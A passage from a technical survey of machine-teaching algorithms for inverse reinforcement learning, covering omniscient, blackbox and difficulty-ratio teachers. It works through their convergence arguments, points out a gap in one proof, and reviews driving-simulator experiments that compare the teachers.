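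The omniscient teacher does worse at first because its target does not reflect how much reward each mistake loses. With a target of (4, 80), which is proportional to the true reward weights, it would also begin with road B. In general, if λ* is a large multiple of w and the learner's weights are still small, λ* − λₜ points in nearly the same direction as w, so the two rules mostly agree if the learning rate is small.

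### The cost and accuracy of testing

In their linear-reward experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues used 40 starting states and set both B and k to 5. The learner therefore performs 200 test runs for every five demonstrations, or 40 for each one, but they count only the demonstrations as teaching effort. A program can easily do the extra runs, but a surgical trainee could not perform 40 operations for each demonstration. Zayanov and colleagues make a similar objection and study a teacher that receives only one trajectory per round.

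Even this much testing can mislead the teacher. The learner with weights (0, 1) acts correctly on road B with probability 0.73, so it passes all five tests there about 21% of the time. The teacher then estimates a gap of zero on road B, where mistakes are more serious, and shows road A for the next five rounds unless the learner also passes every test on road A.

Accurate estimates also go out of date between tests. Kamalaruban and colleagues noticed that their teacher kept picking the same kind of task until it had new test results, so its choices came in blocks of five.

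Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measured how much outdated information about the learner slows teaching in a related setting. Their simulated learner infers reward weights from pairs of trajectories that a teacher has ranked. Four teachers take turns, and each sees only its own lessons, so it may teach something the learner already knows. With 20 features, these teachers need about 22 rounds to bring the learner to a set level of agreement with the true reward, compared with 16 for teachers whose information is always current. A learner that chooses its own questions needs about 32, so even teachers with outdated information are useful. If the learner starts each teacher's turn by showing that teacher a pair chosen to correct the teacher's estimate of what the learner knows, the teachers need only about 19 rounds.

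At the other extreme, a teacher may have no access to the learner. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) gives such a teacher a fixed pool of demonstrations to put in order. If the teacher drops every term of the greedy rule that depends on the learner, it shows the demonstrations with the highest true reward first. On three 20 × 20 grids, with 100 demonstrations each shown once, this order left the learner's feature expectation 0.022 to 0.029 away from the teacher's, compared with 0.044 to 0.053 for random order. On a Tower of Hanoi puzzle the improvement was smaller, from 0.052 with random order to 0.040. Order had a large influence here because the learning rate was 1/t, so early demonstrations moved the weights much more than late ones. The experiments did not include a teacher that tests the learner, so they do not show how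 much testing would add.

### Convergence

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove convergence only for the omniscient teacher, and Yengera and colleagues describe BBOXTEACHER as a heuristic without a guarantee. The rule does at least stop correctly, because a largest gap of zero over all starting states means the learner earns as much reward as the teacher from each of them.

Neither paper gives a guarantee, but one is possible in a favourable case. Suppose the true reward is w · φ in the learner's features, every action has a deterministic outcome, the tests are exact, and the learner is a sequential MCE-IRL learner with a constant learning rate η. We can then measure progress by the distance from λ to kw, where k is a large number. The teacher doesn't need to know kw or calculate the distance.

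If the chosen demonstration has a reward gap of h, then w · g = −h, and its usefulness relative to kw is

(λ − kw) · g = kh + λ · g

The last term can be negative, but only to a limited extent. By the learner's own estimate, the demonstration can beat its current behaviour by no more than the soft policy's bonus for randomness, which is at most log A / (1 − γ) with A actions. If L is the greatest length of a feature expectation, each demonstration reduces the squared distance to kw by at least

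2η ( kh − c ), where c = log A / (1 − γ) + 2ηL²

Now set k = 2c/ε. As long as the largest gap is at least ε, every demonstration reduces the squared distance by at least 2ηc. A learner whose weights start at zero has a squared distance of k²‖w‖² to cover, so the largest gap must fall below ε within

2c‖w‖² / (ηε²)

demonstrations, provided that the learner's bound z is at least k‖w‖. The teacher can stop at that point because it measures the gap itself. If each estimated gap is wrong by at most e, the chosen gap is within 2e of the largest, so the same number of demonstrations brings the largest gap below ε + 2e.

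This guarantee is of order 1/ε², much weaker than the omniscient teacher's log(1/ε), but it does not require richness. It is also very loose. With penalties of 0.5 and 10 for mistakes and starting weights of zero, it guarantees only that the largest gap falls below 1 within 540 demonstrations, while the blackbox teacher needs ten.

### Tasks the learner cannot represent

The argument fails if the learner's features can't express the true reward, because w · g = −h no longer holds. Suppose there is also a road D, where the wrong action gives 10 less reward than the right one, but both have the feature vector (0, 0). The learner can't tell them apart, so it always chooses at random and its expected loss stays at 5.

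For the learner with weights (0, 1), the gaps on roads A, B and D are 0.25, 2.69 and 5, and the blackbox teacher shows road D, which has the largest gap. The demonstration's feature total equals the learner's, so the weights don't change, and the teacher shows road D again in every later round. A random teacher would waste only a third of its demonstrations on road D. An omniscient teacher would not choose road D while another road could bring the weights closer to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues found that their blackbox teacher got stuck this way on one driving task when the learner's reward model was linear.

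The teacher could watch for gaps that don't shrink and set those tasks aside, but it could mistake slow progress for none. Suppose a learner has a weight of −4 on a road where each mistake adds 10 to the loss. It almost always acts wrongly, and its expected loss is 9.82. One demonstration reduces this by only 0.29, which is too little to detect with five test runs. With a weight of 0, the expected loss would be 5 and one demonstration would reduce it by 1.22. The teacher therefore can't use the size of the gap, which shows how much the learner has left to learn, to predict how much the next demonstration will help.

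Other methods address the mismatch itself. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) defines a teaching risk, which measures how much worse than optimal a policy could be when it looks optimal to a learner with the wrong features. The teacher reduces this risk by giving the learner new features. On road D, it would add one that distinguishes the two actions. In *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), the learner has constraints that the teacher doesn't know. The teacher observes the learner's feature totals after each round and changes the policy it demonstrates, instead of repeating behaviour the learner can't match.

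### The need for the true reward

BBOXTEACHER must be able to estimate numerically how bad each mistake is, but the estimates do not always have to be accurate. In the two-road example, the teacher would choose road B first if its estimate for the mistake there were above 0.93. With an estimate of 2 instead of 10, it would still start with road B but would move on to road A sooner.

Still, people often use IRL because they can demonstrate a task but can't write down its reward. If the learner is a program and the teacher has the reward in a form the learner can use, the teacher could give it the reward directly. The rule is therefore better suited to teaching people, for example on a driving or surgical simulator that already scores each attempt. Yengera and colleagues add that the rule can't help a learner that must order demonstrations itself, without a teacher or access to the true reward.

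## Ranking demonstrations by difficulty for teacher and learner

Yengera and colleagues rank demonstrations by comparing how likely the teacher and the learner each are to take the demonstrated actions. This doesn't require the numerical reward that the blackbox teacher needs. Their difficulty-ratio teacher shows the demonstration that is hardest for the learner relative to how hard it is for the teacher. It needs the learner's current policy, but not the learner's features, learning rate or update rule.

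### The ratio rule

The difficulty of a demonstration ξ for a policy π is one over the probability that the policy takes all the demonstrated actions:

Ψ(ξ; π) = 1 / ( π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … )

A demonstration of three actions has a difficulty of 8 under a policy that takes each action with probability 0.5, and a difficulty of 1, the lowest possible, under a policy that always takes them. Liu and colleagues instead use "difficulty" to mean the squared length of the gradient.

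In each round the teacher shows the demonstration with the highest value of

Ψ(ξ; learner's policy) / Ψ(ξ; teacher's policy)

This equals the probability of the demonstrated actions under the teacher's policy divided by their probability under the learner's.

Dividing by the teacher's difficulty discounts choices that don't matter. Suppose a road has four equally good lanes, and both teacher and learner pick one at random. Any demonstration there has a difficulty of 4 for the learner, higher than on a road where the learner acts correctly half the time. A teacher that ranked demonstrations only by the learner's difficulty would keep showing the four-lane road, although the learner has nothing to learn from it. The difficulty for the teacher is also 4, so the ratio is 1.

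The two roads on which the omniscient and blackbox teachers disagreed are a useful test. The learner's weights are (0, 1), the target weights are (4, 4), and a mistake loses 0.5 on road A and 10 on road B. If the teacher follows the soft policy for the target weights, the difficulties are as follows.

| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability of acting correctly | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Difficulty for the learner | 2.00 | 1.37 |
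| Difficulty for the teacher | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Ratio | 1.96 | 1.34 |

Like the omniscient teacher, the difficulty-ratio teacher shows road A and divides its demonstrations between the roads in the same way over ten rounds. Its learner therefore also ends with a higher expected loss than the blackbox teacher's. The difficulty ratio depends on how often the learner errs and contains no direct information about the cost.

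Ratios multiply along a trajectory. If one trip covered road A and then road B, its ratio would be 1.96 × 1.34, or 2.64, and the teacher would prefer it to either road alone. This makes sense if every demonstration takes the same effort, because the longer trip corrects both weights at once. If longer demonstrations take more effort, the teacher would have to account for their length.

### Why the ratio favours useful demonstrations

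The rule makes no mention of weights, yet under certain conditions it ranks demonstrations by how far they push the learner towards λ*. Suppose that every action has a deterministic outcome, trajectories are finite, there is no discounting, and the reward is linear in the learner's features. The teacher follows the soft policy with weights λ*. The soft values of the later states then cancel, as they did for the sequential MCE-IRL learner, and the log-probability of the demonstrated actions under weights λ is

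λ · μ(ξ) − V_λ(s₀)

where V_λ(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under those weights. Subtracting the learner's log-probability from the teacher's gives the logarithm of the ratio:

log ratio = (λ* − λₜ) · μ(ξ) − V_λ*(s₀) + V_λₜ(s₀)

The usefulness term in the omniscient rule is

(λₜ − λ*) · g = (λ* − λₜ) · ( μ(ξ) − μ(πₜ, s₀) )

Both expressions contain (λ* − λₜ) · μ(ξ), and everything else in them depends only on the starting state. Therefore

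log ratio = usefulness − K(s₀)

where K(s₀) is the same for every demonstration that starts in s₀. Among those demonstrations, the one with the highest ratio is also the most useful. The difficulty-ratio teacher thus keeps the usefulness term of the omniscient rule and drops the other term, η²‖g‖², which penalises long steps.

The constant K(s₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's distribution of trajectories to the teacher's, so it is never negative. A ratio above 1 therefore guarantees that the demonstration has positive usefulness, and a small enough step on it will bring the learner closer to the target. A useful demonstration can also have a ratio below 1.

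The log ratio is also the learner's loss minus the loss under the target weights, which Liu and colleagues' surrogate teacher uses as a lower bound on usefulness. This bound is lower than the actual usefulness by K(s₀), which is 1.33 on road A.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

A teacher usually chooses between starting states too, and K(s₀) can then change the ranking. With a target of (4, 80) on the same two roads, the usefulness of a demonstration is 2.0 on road A and 21.2 on road B, so the omniscient teacher would switch to road B. The difficulty-ratio teacher still shows road A, because the difficulty ratio on road B rises only from 1.34 to 1.37 when the teacher already acts correctly there 98% of the time.

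This insensitivity has advantages. A teacher that never makes mistakes can have arbitrarily large target weights, so distance to the target is a poor measure of what the learner still has to learn. For this teacher, all its own demonstrations have a difficulty of 1, so the rule picks the one the learner is least likely to produce. If mistakes on the two roads were equally serious, road A would be the better choice because the learner makes more of them there. In this example they are not, so ignoring the larger target weight on road B is a disadvantage.

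Another discrepancy arises because the sequential MCE-IRL learner discounts later actions, while the difficulty score counts every action in full. With γ = 0.9, an action 20 steps into a demonstration contributes 12% as much to the learner's loss as the first one. The ratio rule could therefore select a demonstration because the learner's policy assigns low probability to a late action, even if that action hardly affects the learner's weights. Discounting each action's log-probability before summing would restore the equivalence.

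Random outcomes are harder to handle because difficulty scores cover only the actions, not what happens afterwards. If the teacher acts correctly but skids onto the grass and the trip ends there, the demonstration has the same ratio as one without the skid, even though the learner's update counts the grass. The simulator used by Kamalaruban and colleagues is nearly deterministic, since an action's result is random only when the car tries to steer off the edge of the road.

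### Small steps and behavioural cloning

By Theorem 1, when a maximum-entropy learner with a linear reward takes small steps, a demonstration brings the learner's weights closer to λ* the harder it is for the learner and the easier it is for the teacher. This follows from the log-ratio equation because, when η is small, the omniscient rule's penalty for long steps is negligible compared with usefulness.

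With larger steps, ignoring the penalty can lead the teacher to choose a demonstration that moves the learner farther from the target. Suppose the learner is at a distance of 2 from the target and the teacher has two demonstrations from the same starting state. At a learning rate of 1, the first would move the weights 0.5 straight towards the target, and the second would move them 0.6 towards it and 3 sideways. The second has the higher usefulness, 1.2 compared with 1.0, so it also has the higher ratio.

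| Learning rate | Distance after the direct demonstration | Distance after the sideways one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 3.311 |
| 0.1 | 1.950 | 1.963 |
| 0.01 | 1.9950 | 1.9942 |

The difficulty-ratio teacher picks the sideways demonstration at every learning rate, but this is the better choice only at the lowest of the three. An omniscient teacher would detect this problem because it has access to η and g. On the two roads with a target of (4, 4), the omitted term does not change the first choice, since the omniscient teacher would show road A at any learning rate below about 13.

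Theorem 3 extends the analysis to behavioural cloning. A cloning learner has no reward function. Its parameters, also written λ here, define the policy directly, and each update takes a gradient step that makes the demonstrated actions more probable. The log ratio is again the difference between two losses, and expanding the loss around the learner's current parameters gives

loss(λₜ) − loss(λ*) ≈ (λₜ − λ*) · g

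The right-hand side is the usefulness. The approximation is accurate only to first order, so it can be poor when the learner is far from the target.

On the two roads, a trip is a single action, so cloning and IRL lead to the same update and the size of the error is easy to check. With weights of (0, 1), the usefulness on road A is 2.00 and the log ratio is 0.67. At (3.5, 3.5), they are 0.015 and 0.012. In longer tasks, the error also depends on which states a demonstration passes through, so even among demonstrations from the same starting state, the one with the highest ratio may not help a cloning learner most.

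The main attraction of the approach is that the same rule works for learners that infer a reward function and learners that copy actions directly. The difficulty-ratio teacher can choose a demonstration without identifying which kind of learner it has, provided that it can predict how the learner would act.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Theorem 2 is meant to give the difficulty-ratio teacher a guarantee like the omniscient teacher's. It states that the learner's weights get within ε of λ* after a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε). Yengera and colleagues describe the technical conditions as mild, but a check of the proof in their appendix suggests they are so strict that the theorem covers almost no teaching. The argument that follows does not come from the paper or a published critique.

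The difficulty lies in where the theorem places its richness assumption. A learner moves by the difference between two feature totals, the demonstration's and its own. Kamalaruban and colleagues assume that this difference points almost straight at the target. The later theorem makes the assumption about the demonstration's total alone:

μ(ξₜ) = c (λ* − λₜ) + δ

Here δ is again a deviation of length at most Δ. Let L be the greatest length of a feature total, η a constant learning rate, D the starting distance from the target, and β the smallest value of ηc over all rounds. Substituting the assumption into the update leaves the learner's own feature expectation behind:

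λₜ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − ηc)(λₜ − λ*) + ηδ − η μ(πₜ, s₀)

The last two terms act as errors, with a combined length of up to η(Δ + L). The rest of the argument takes four steps:

1. To bring the learner within ε, the proof needs η(Δ + L) to be at most ε²β²/4, or smaller still once it includes its other factors.
2. The definitions make β less than 1, because no step may aim beyond the target.
3. In the first round, the part of the demonstration's total that points towards the target has length cD. It cannot be longer than the whole total, so cD ≤ L. This gives β ≤ ηL/D, or D ≤ ηL/β.
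4. Combining these results gives D ≤ ηL/β ≤ η(Δ + L)/β ≤ ε²β/4 < ε²/4.

If δ could also point along the line to the target, step 3 would give D ≤ η(Δ + L)/β, and the conclusion would be the same.

When ε is below 4, ε²/4 is less than ε, so the learner must already be within ε of the target before teaching begins. For a tolerance of 0.1, it would have to start within 0.0025 of the target. A tolerance of 4 or more is too loose to be of much use, at least on the two roads, where a learner with weights of zero is only 3.1 away from the target of (2.2, 2.2).

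The learner at (0, 1) with a target of (4, 4) illustrates the conflict. Its starting distance is 5, the longest feature total is 1, and the learning rate is 1, so β can be at most 0.2. The proof then requires 1 + Δ to be no more than 0.01ε², so ε must be at least 10. The theorem therefore guarantees only that this learner will get within 10 of the target, although its distance is never more than 5.

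Tighter algebra does not remove the problem. The triangle-inequality argument that relaxed the omniscient teacher's conditions would require only η(Δ + L)/β ≤ ε/2 here. But D is at most ηL/β, so the starting distance would still have to be ε/2 or less. The learner's own behaviour creates an error as large as the demonstration's effect on the learner, and no choice of demonstration can make that error small.

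Yengera and colleagues last revised the paper on 16 December 2021, and its version history lists no later correction.

### Repairing the guarantee

The remedy is to put the assumption back on the difference between the demonstration and the learner's behaviour, as in Kamalaruban and colleagues:

μ(ξₜ) − μ(πₜ, s₀) = c (λ* − λₜ) + δ

The error then no longer contains the learner's feature expectation, and the omniscient teacher's convergence argument applies unchanged. The rate is again logarithmic, and the starting distance can be larger than ε.

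The repaired assumption must be stronger for the difficulty-ratio teacher than for the omniscient one. If any available demonstration is rich, the omniscient teacher's choice brings the learner at least as close to the target as that demonstration would. The difficulty-ratio teacher might pass over the rich demonstration for one with a higher ratio, like the sideways demonstration above. The assumption therefore has to hold for the demonstrations that the rule selects, which the rule does not ensure. All the limits on richness near the target also apply.

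A guarantee of slower convergence is possible without richness. Assume again that outcomes are deterministic, rewards are linear and undiscounted, and the teacher follows the soft policy for λ*, where λ* is within the learner's bound. Assume also that the teacher can show any trajectory this policy might produce. The average log ratio over the teacher's trajectories from a starting state equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's behaviour to the learner's. The highest log ratio is at least this average, so if the divergence is at least κ from some starting state, the teacher has a demonstration with a log ratio of at least κ.

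Usefulness is never less than the log ratio, and the gradient is never longer than 2L, so each such demonstration reduces the squared distance to λ* by at least

2ηκ − 4η²L²

For a learning rate of κ/(4L²), the reduction is κ²/(4L²). The highest log ratio must then fall below κ within

4L²D² / κ²

demonstrations. The teacher can tell when this happens because it calculates the ratios anyway. At that point the learner's behaviour is close to the teacher's from every starting state, even if its weights are still some way from λ*.

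This bound grows like 1/κ², much faster than a logarithm, and it requires a learning rate that the teacher may be unable to set. It is also loose. For the learner at (0, 1) with a target of (4, 4) and κ = 0.1, the learning rate would be 0.025 and the bound is 10,000 demonstrations, while the actual number is about 600. But a task can satisfy the bound's assumptions even when richness fails, as the two-road task does. The gap in the published proof is therefore no reason to think that the method fails, and in the 2021 driving experiments it sped up learning.

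### What the teacher still has to observe

The rule needs the probability of each demonstrated action under the learner's policy, but not the learner's update rule. A program can report these probabilities, but a teacher would have to estimate a person's from tests, and errors in small probabilities have large effects on a ratio. If a learner acts correctly on some road 10% of the time, it fails five tests in a row with probability 0.59. The teacher would then estimate a probability of zero and an infinite difficulty. The blackbox teacher's estimate of average reward would also be wrong, but by a limited amount.

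The teacher can keep the ratio finite by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. No successes in five tests would then give an estimate of 1/7 and a difficulty of 7. For long demonstrations, counting complete matches would require hundreds of tests, because a learner that takes each of 20 demonstrated actions with probability 0.8 reproduces the whole sequence only about 1% of the time. The teacher has to estimate the learner's choices state by state instead, including in states along the teacher's route that the learner seldom reaches.

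This teacher can also get stuck on one road if the learner's features are inadequate. On road D, the learner cannot distinguish the right action from the wrong one, so it acts correctly half the time however many demonstrations it sees. If the teacher always acts correctly, the ratio there stays at 2. A single demonstration on road A lowers that road's ratio from 2 to 1.61, and road D has the highest ratio in every later round. The theory avoids this situation by assuming that the teacher's policy is a soft policy in the learner's own features. Such a teacher would also act at random on road D, making the ratio 1, but it would teach that road poorly.

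### Ordering demonstrations without a teacher

Sometimes a learner has a collection of demonstrations but no teacher to choose among them. For this case, Yengera and colleagues replace the teacher's difficulty in their rule with a difficulty score designed for the task, such as the length of the route in a route-finding task. The learner knows its current policy exactly, so it can calculate its own difficulty for each demonstration without tests. It then favours demonstrations that are currently hard for it but easy according to the task's score.

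The derivation above does not carry over to this variant because a task score is not a probability, so the scale of the score matters. For example, if one demonstration has length 5 and difficulty 8 for the learner, and another has length 20 and difficulty 30, dividing by length gives 1.6 and 1.5, which puts the short route first. Dividing by the square root of length gives 3.6 and 6.7, which puts the long route first. Both scores account for longer routes being harder, but they produce opposite orders, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

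Yengera and colleagues found that the variant helped on navigation tasks. To apply it to a new task, someone would have to choose a score and test whether the resulting order speeds up learning. When a teacher's policy is available, the teacher's and learner's difficulties are automatically on the same scale, since both are based on the probabilities of the same actions.

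## How the teachers compare in a driving simulator

Nearly all the measurements of these teachers come from one small driving simulator. Kamalaruban and colleagues introduced it in their 2018 workshop paper and enlarged it in their 2019 paper, where they tested the omniscient and blackbox teachers. In 2021 Yengera and colleagues used it to compare the difficulty-ratio teacher with those two teachers.

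### Roads, rewards and steering

Each road is two lanes wide and ten cells long, and each of its 20 cells is a state. The car starts in the bottom-left cell and moves forward one cell per step, whichever action it takes. Nothing else on the road moves. The 2019 simulator has nine types of road.

| Type | What is on the road |
|---|---|
| T0 | Very few other cars |
| T1 | Many other cars, with a 25% chance of meeting one |
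| T2 | Stones in the right lane |
| T3 | Stones and cars |
| T4 | Grass in the right lane |
| T5 | Grass and cars |
| T6 | Grass in the right lane, and pedestrians |
| T7 | A right lane reserved for high-occupancy vehicles (HOV), meaning cars that carry several people |
| T8 | An HOV lane with police at some points |

Eight features describe each cell, and the true reward in the 2019 experiment with linear rewards gives them these weights:

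| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stone | −1 |
| Grass | −0.5 |
| Car | −5 |
| Pedestrian | −10 |
| HOV lane | −1 |
| Police | 0 |
| Car in the next cell | −2 |
| Pedestrian in the next cell | −5 |

The HOV reward changes sign between experiments, so results for the HOV roads are not directly comparable. It is −1 in the workshop paper and in the 2019 experiment with linear rewards. In the 2019 experiment with non-linear rewards and in the 2021 study, it is +1, with a penalty of −5 if police are present. Zayanov and colleagues, who reused the simulator in 2023, also set it to +1 but made the police neutral.

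The car can steer left, steer right or go straight. Steering left from the left lane, or right from the right lane, puts it in either lane with equal probability. From each lane, therefore, one action leads to the left lane, one to the right lane and one to a random lane.

These steering rules make the task simpler than it looks. Because the car can reach either lane on the next row from wherever it is now, a bad choice has no lasting consequences. The soft value of the rest of the road is the same from both lanes, so it cancels out of the learner's decision. Only the rewards of the two cells directly ahead matter. If the learner's weights make the left cell better by d, the soft policy enters it with probability

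( exp(γd/2) + ½ ) / ( exp(γd/2) + exp(−γd/2) + 1 )

A trip is therefore nine separate choices, each much like a choice on the two roads. With the true weights and γ = 0.99, the value Zayanov and colleagues use, the learner would stay off the grass only 58% of the time and out of the HOV lane 66%, so the target weights have to be considerably larger than the true ones.

The simulator also hides most of the difference between learning a reward and copying actions. The cloning learner that Zayanov and colleagues test scores each action by the expected features of the next cell, which here gives the same set of policies as a soft learner with a linear reward. A teaching rule that works for both kinds of learner in this simulator might still fail for one on a task that needs planning.

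### The 2019 experiment with linear rewards

Kamalaruban and colleagues used five roads of each type from T0 to T7, for a total of 40 roads and 800 states. They first trained the learner on demonstrations from T0 to T3, so it could already avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to avoid grass, pedestrians and the HOV lane. The blackbox teacher tested the learner every five rounds. The results are averages over ten runs.

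The omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, as expected, since it is the only one of the three teachers that aims at those weights. The blackbox teacher was slower but clearly faster than the random teacher. The gap in expected reward, which Kamalaruban and colleagues plotted separately for T4 and T7, also shrank as the weights approached the target.

On T7 the blackbox teacher closed the reward gap faster than the omniscient one. Kamalaruban and colleagues attribute this to the blackbox teacher's rule, which picks the road where the learner currently loses the most reward. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the learner's weights for grass and the HOV lane are both zero, it drives in the right lane for about half of the nine cells after the start, and loses about 4.5 in reward on T7 but only 2.25 on T4. The blackbox teacher therefore has reason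 to teach about the HOV lane before the grass, while the omniscient teacher's order depends on how far each weight is from its target.

In the workshop paper, Kamalaruban and colleagues found a related pattern using a smaller version of the simulator, with one road of each type and 30 repetitions. The omniscient teacher's advantage over the random teacher was larger on T7 than on T4, and they concluded that teaching helps most with skills that come up rarely. Grass appears on three of the eight road types and the HOV lane on only one, so a random teacher shows the HOV lane a third as often as grass.

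The learner's earlier training also favours the adaptive teachers. Half of the random teacher's demonstrations come from T0 to T3, where the learner already drives well. A teacher that knew about this training and skipped those roads, without ever testing the learner, would teach the new skills about twice as fast as the random teacher. The 2019 paper has no such baseline, so its results don't separate the benefit of watching the learner from the benefit of knowing its history.

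### A road the learner could not represent

Kamalaruban and colleagues used only T0, T1, T2, T4 and T8 in the experiment with non-linear rewards, and they trained the learner on the first three beforehand. On T8 the teacher drives in the HOV lane but leaves it to pass the police.

A linear reward cannot produce this behaviour if the police feature is present in both lanes at those points. The rewards of the HOV lane and the left lane then differ only by the HOV weight, with or without police, so the learner can only prefer the HOV lane everywhere or nowhere.

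Neither the blackbox teacher nor the random one made progress on T8 with a linear learner. The blackbox teacher got stuck on T8, as it would on road D, and its learner had a worse overall reward gap than the random teacher's learner. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as an artefact of the selection rule. The only other new skill in this experiment was avoiding the grass on T4. The blackbox teacher never got to T4 because it was stuck on T8, whereas the random teacher showed T4 in one demonstration out of five.

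They then gave the learner a reward function with 16 weights, eight in a vector u and eight in a vector v:

R(s) = u · φ(s) + ( v · φ(s) )²

The square contains the product of the HOV and police features, which the learner needs in order to treat the combination differently. With this learner, the blackbox teacher no longer got stuck and reduced the reward gap much faster than the random teacher. The result depends on matching the learner's reward model to the task, which a teacher of people could not do.

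### Why the omniscient teacher fell behind

Yengera and colleagues gave all the teachers a non-linear reward of this kind. In each round, the teacher chose a starting state and showed all its demonstrations from there together. On average over ten repetitions, the difficulty-ratio teacher beat the omniscient teacher, SCOT and the random teacher, and did about as well as the blackbox teacher.

Yengera and colleagues explain that the omniscient teacher loses, despite its complete knowledge of the learner, because it steers towards one fixed set of weights, which can be a poor target when the learning problem is not convex. In a convex problem, any weights on the straight line between two good solutions are also good. Learning a linear reward is convex in this sense, but learning the squared reward above is not.

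In T8, for example, suppose a cell with both police and an HOV lane is worth −5 in total, and u has weights of −2 for HOV and −3 for police. The table shows the rewards for three choices of v.

| v for HOV and police | HOV lane, no police | Left lane, police | HOV lane, police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 and −1.73 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 and 0 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| −1.73 and 1.73 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

The weights in the top and bottom rows define the same reward, so a learner with either set drives correctly. The weights in the middle row are halfway between those two sets, and a learner with the middle weights avoids the HOV lane even where there are no police.

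Suppose the omniscient teacher's target is the top row. A learner in the bottom row already has the right reward but is 4.9 away from the target, while a learner in the middle row behaves worse but is only 2.4 away. Moving from the bottom row to the middle row is therefore progress by the omniscient teacher's measure. The blackbox and difficulty-ratio teachers avoid this mistake because they depend only on how the learner drives.

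The 2021 result therefore does not show that knowing the learner's weights is a disadvantage. An omniscient teacher could use those weights to predict the learner's policy after each possible demonstration, and choose the demonstration that leaves the smallest reward gap. None of the driving experiments includes such a teacher, although it would give a better idea of how much the blackbox teacher loses by not knowing the weights.

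### Using half of the ratio

Yengera and colleagues include two baselines that each use only one part of their rule. One ranks demonstrations only by how easy they are for the teacher, and the other ranks them only by how hard they are for the learner.

How much each half of the ratio contributes depends on how the teacher breaks ties. If the teacher picks at random among equally good actions, the learner-only version can waste demonstrations on empty roads, as it would on the four-lane road. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the learner-only version makes the same choices as the full ratio, and the teacher-only version cannot rank the demonstrations.

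Outside the driving simulator, each half has worked by itself. On three grids, Troussard and colleagues ordered a fixed pool of demonstrations from most to least probable under the true reward weights. The learner's final error in feature expectation was 0.023 to 0.030, almost the same as when they ordered the demonstrations by reward.

They also let the learner choose from the whole pool. At first it used only demonstrations that its current policy already made fairly probable, and it admitted harder ones later. With the best setting, its error was 0.021 to 0.026, compared with 0.044 to 0.052 for a learner that used the full pool at every step. This order starts with what is easy for the learner, while the difficulty ratio favours what is hard for it. Both can help because the two learners face different problems. The learning rate shrank during these grid experiments, so later demonstrations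 could do little to correct an unsuitable one at the start.

### Testing the learner less often

Yengera and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the teacher tested the learner only every 40 steps. If each round of testing is the same size, this takes an eighth as many test runs as testing every five steps.

The drawback is longer runs of the same road between tests, which waste demonstrations. For example, if the two-road learner starts with a weight of zero on road A and sees that road 40 times in a row, its chance of a mistake there falls from 50% to 17% after five demonstrations and to 2.5% after all 40. The last 35 demonstrations reduce it by less than half as much as the first five.

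A teacher could reduce this waste without further tests by spreading its demonstrations over the few roads with the highest scores. It could also lower a road's score each time it shows that road, assuming that the learner has improved there.

### The order in which the teachers introduce skills

The selection rules choose roads in a recognisable order, although none of them specifies that order in advance. Kamalaruban and colleagues recorded which roads the blackbox teacher chose for three learners, one trained only on T0, one on T0 to T3, and one on T0 to T5. In each case, the teacher concentrated on roads with something new to learn. For the learner trained on T0 to T3, it mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or an HOV lane.

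The omniscient teacher in the workshop paper did the same. It also followed a clear order when teaching a learner that had trained on T0 to T5 and still had to learn about pedestrians and the HOV lane. It began with T7 alone and added T6 later. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as moving from an easier task to a harder one, because HOV cells make up 50% of T7 while pedestrians occupy only 10% of T6.

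The same frequencies suggest a reason for the order. A learner that ignores both features drives through about 4.5 HOV cells on a trip along T7 but meets only about 0.9 pedestrians on T6. A demonstration on T7 therefore corrects an error in the feature total that is five times as large, and it moves the HOV weight five times as far as a demonstration on T6 moves the pedestrian weight.

Ranking the lessons by reward could easily reverse their order. With the true weights, those 0.9 pedestrians lower the reward by 9 and the HOV cells lower it by 4.5, before adding the penalty for driving up close behind a pedestrian. A teacher that went by reward would have good reason to start with the pedestrians, as a human instructor presumably would. The progression from easy to hard comes from the omniscient rule and its target weights, so it is weak evidence for any general principle about the order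 of lessons.

### SCOT's result and the baselines still missing

Zayanov and colleagues left SCOT out of their comparison because, they report, it did no better than the random teacher in the 2021 experiment. But that experiment put SCOT at a disadvantage by testing it with gradient learners, which need repetition. SCOT's batches suit learners that enforce every half-space.

After SCOT's batch, Yengera and colleagues continued with random demonstrations, so any lead SCOT had over the random teacher had to come from the batch. SCOT's half-spaces also assume a linear reward, and the reward in this experiment is linear only if the features include one for the combination of police and HOV lane.

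A fairer comparison would repeat the SCOT batch until the learner reached the goal. If SCOT still did worse than the adaptive teachers, that would be evidence for adapting to the learner. SCOT's current result mainly confirms that a gradient learner needs more than one pass through a minimal batch.

All the driving experiments measure the learner on the roads used to teach it. The simulator generates roads at random, so testing the learner on new ones would have been simple. Good driving would probably carry over to new roads when the reward is linear in eight features. This is less certain when the reward has 16 weights and a squared term, because the demonstrations may not cover some combinations of features.

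### Reuse and replication

Kamalaruban, Devidze and Singla worked on both the 2019 and 2021 papers. The only separate group to reuse the simulator, Zayanov and colleagues in Lisbon, confirmed one of the main comparisons. With full access to the learner's policy, the difficulty-ratio teacher needed roughly a third as many demonstrations as the random teacher. Their learners started from random weights instead of earlier training, so skipping roads the learner had already mastered cannot explain the difference.

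They did not rerun the omniscient or blackbox teachers, so the ranking of the adaptive teachers still rests on ten repetitions in the 2021 paper. That ranking could well change with a different reward or learning rate. The advantage over random demonstrations is much better supported, since it appears in all four papers that use the simulator and with several kinds of learner.

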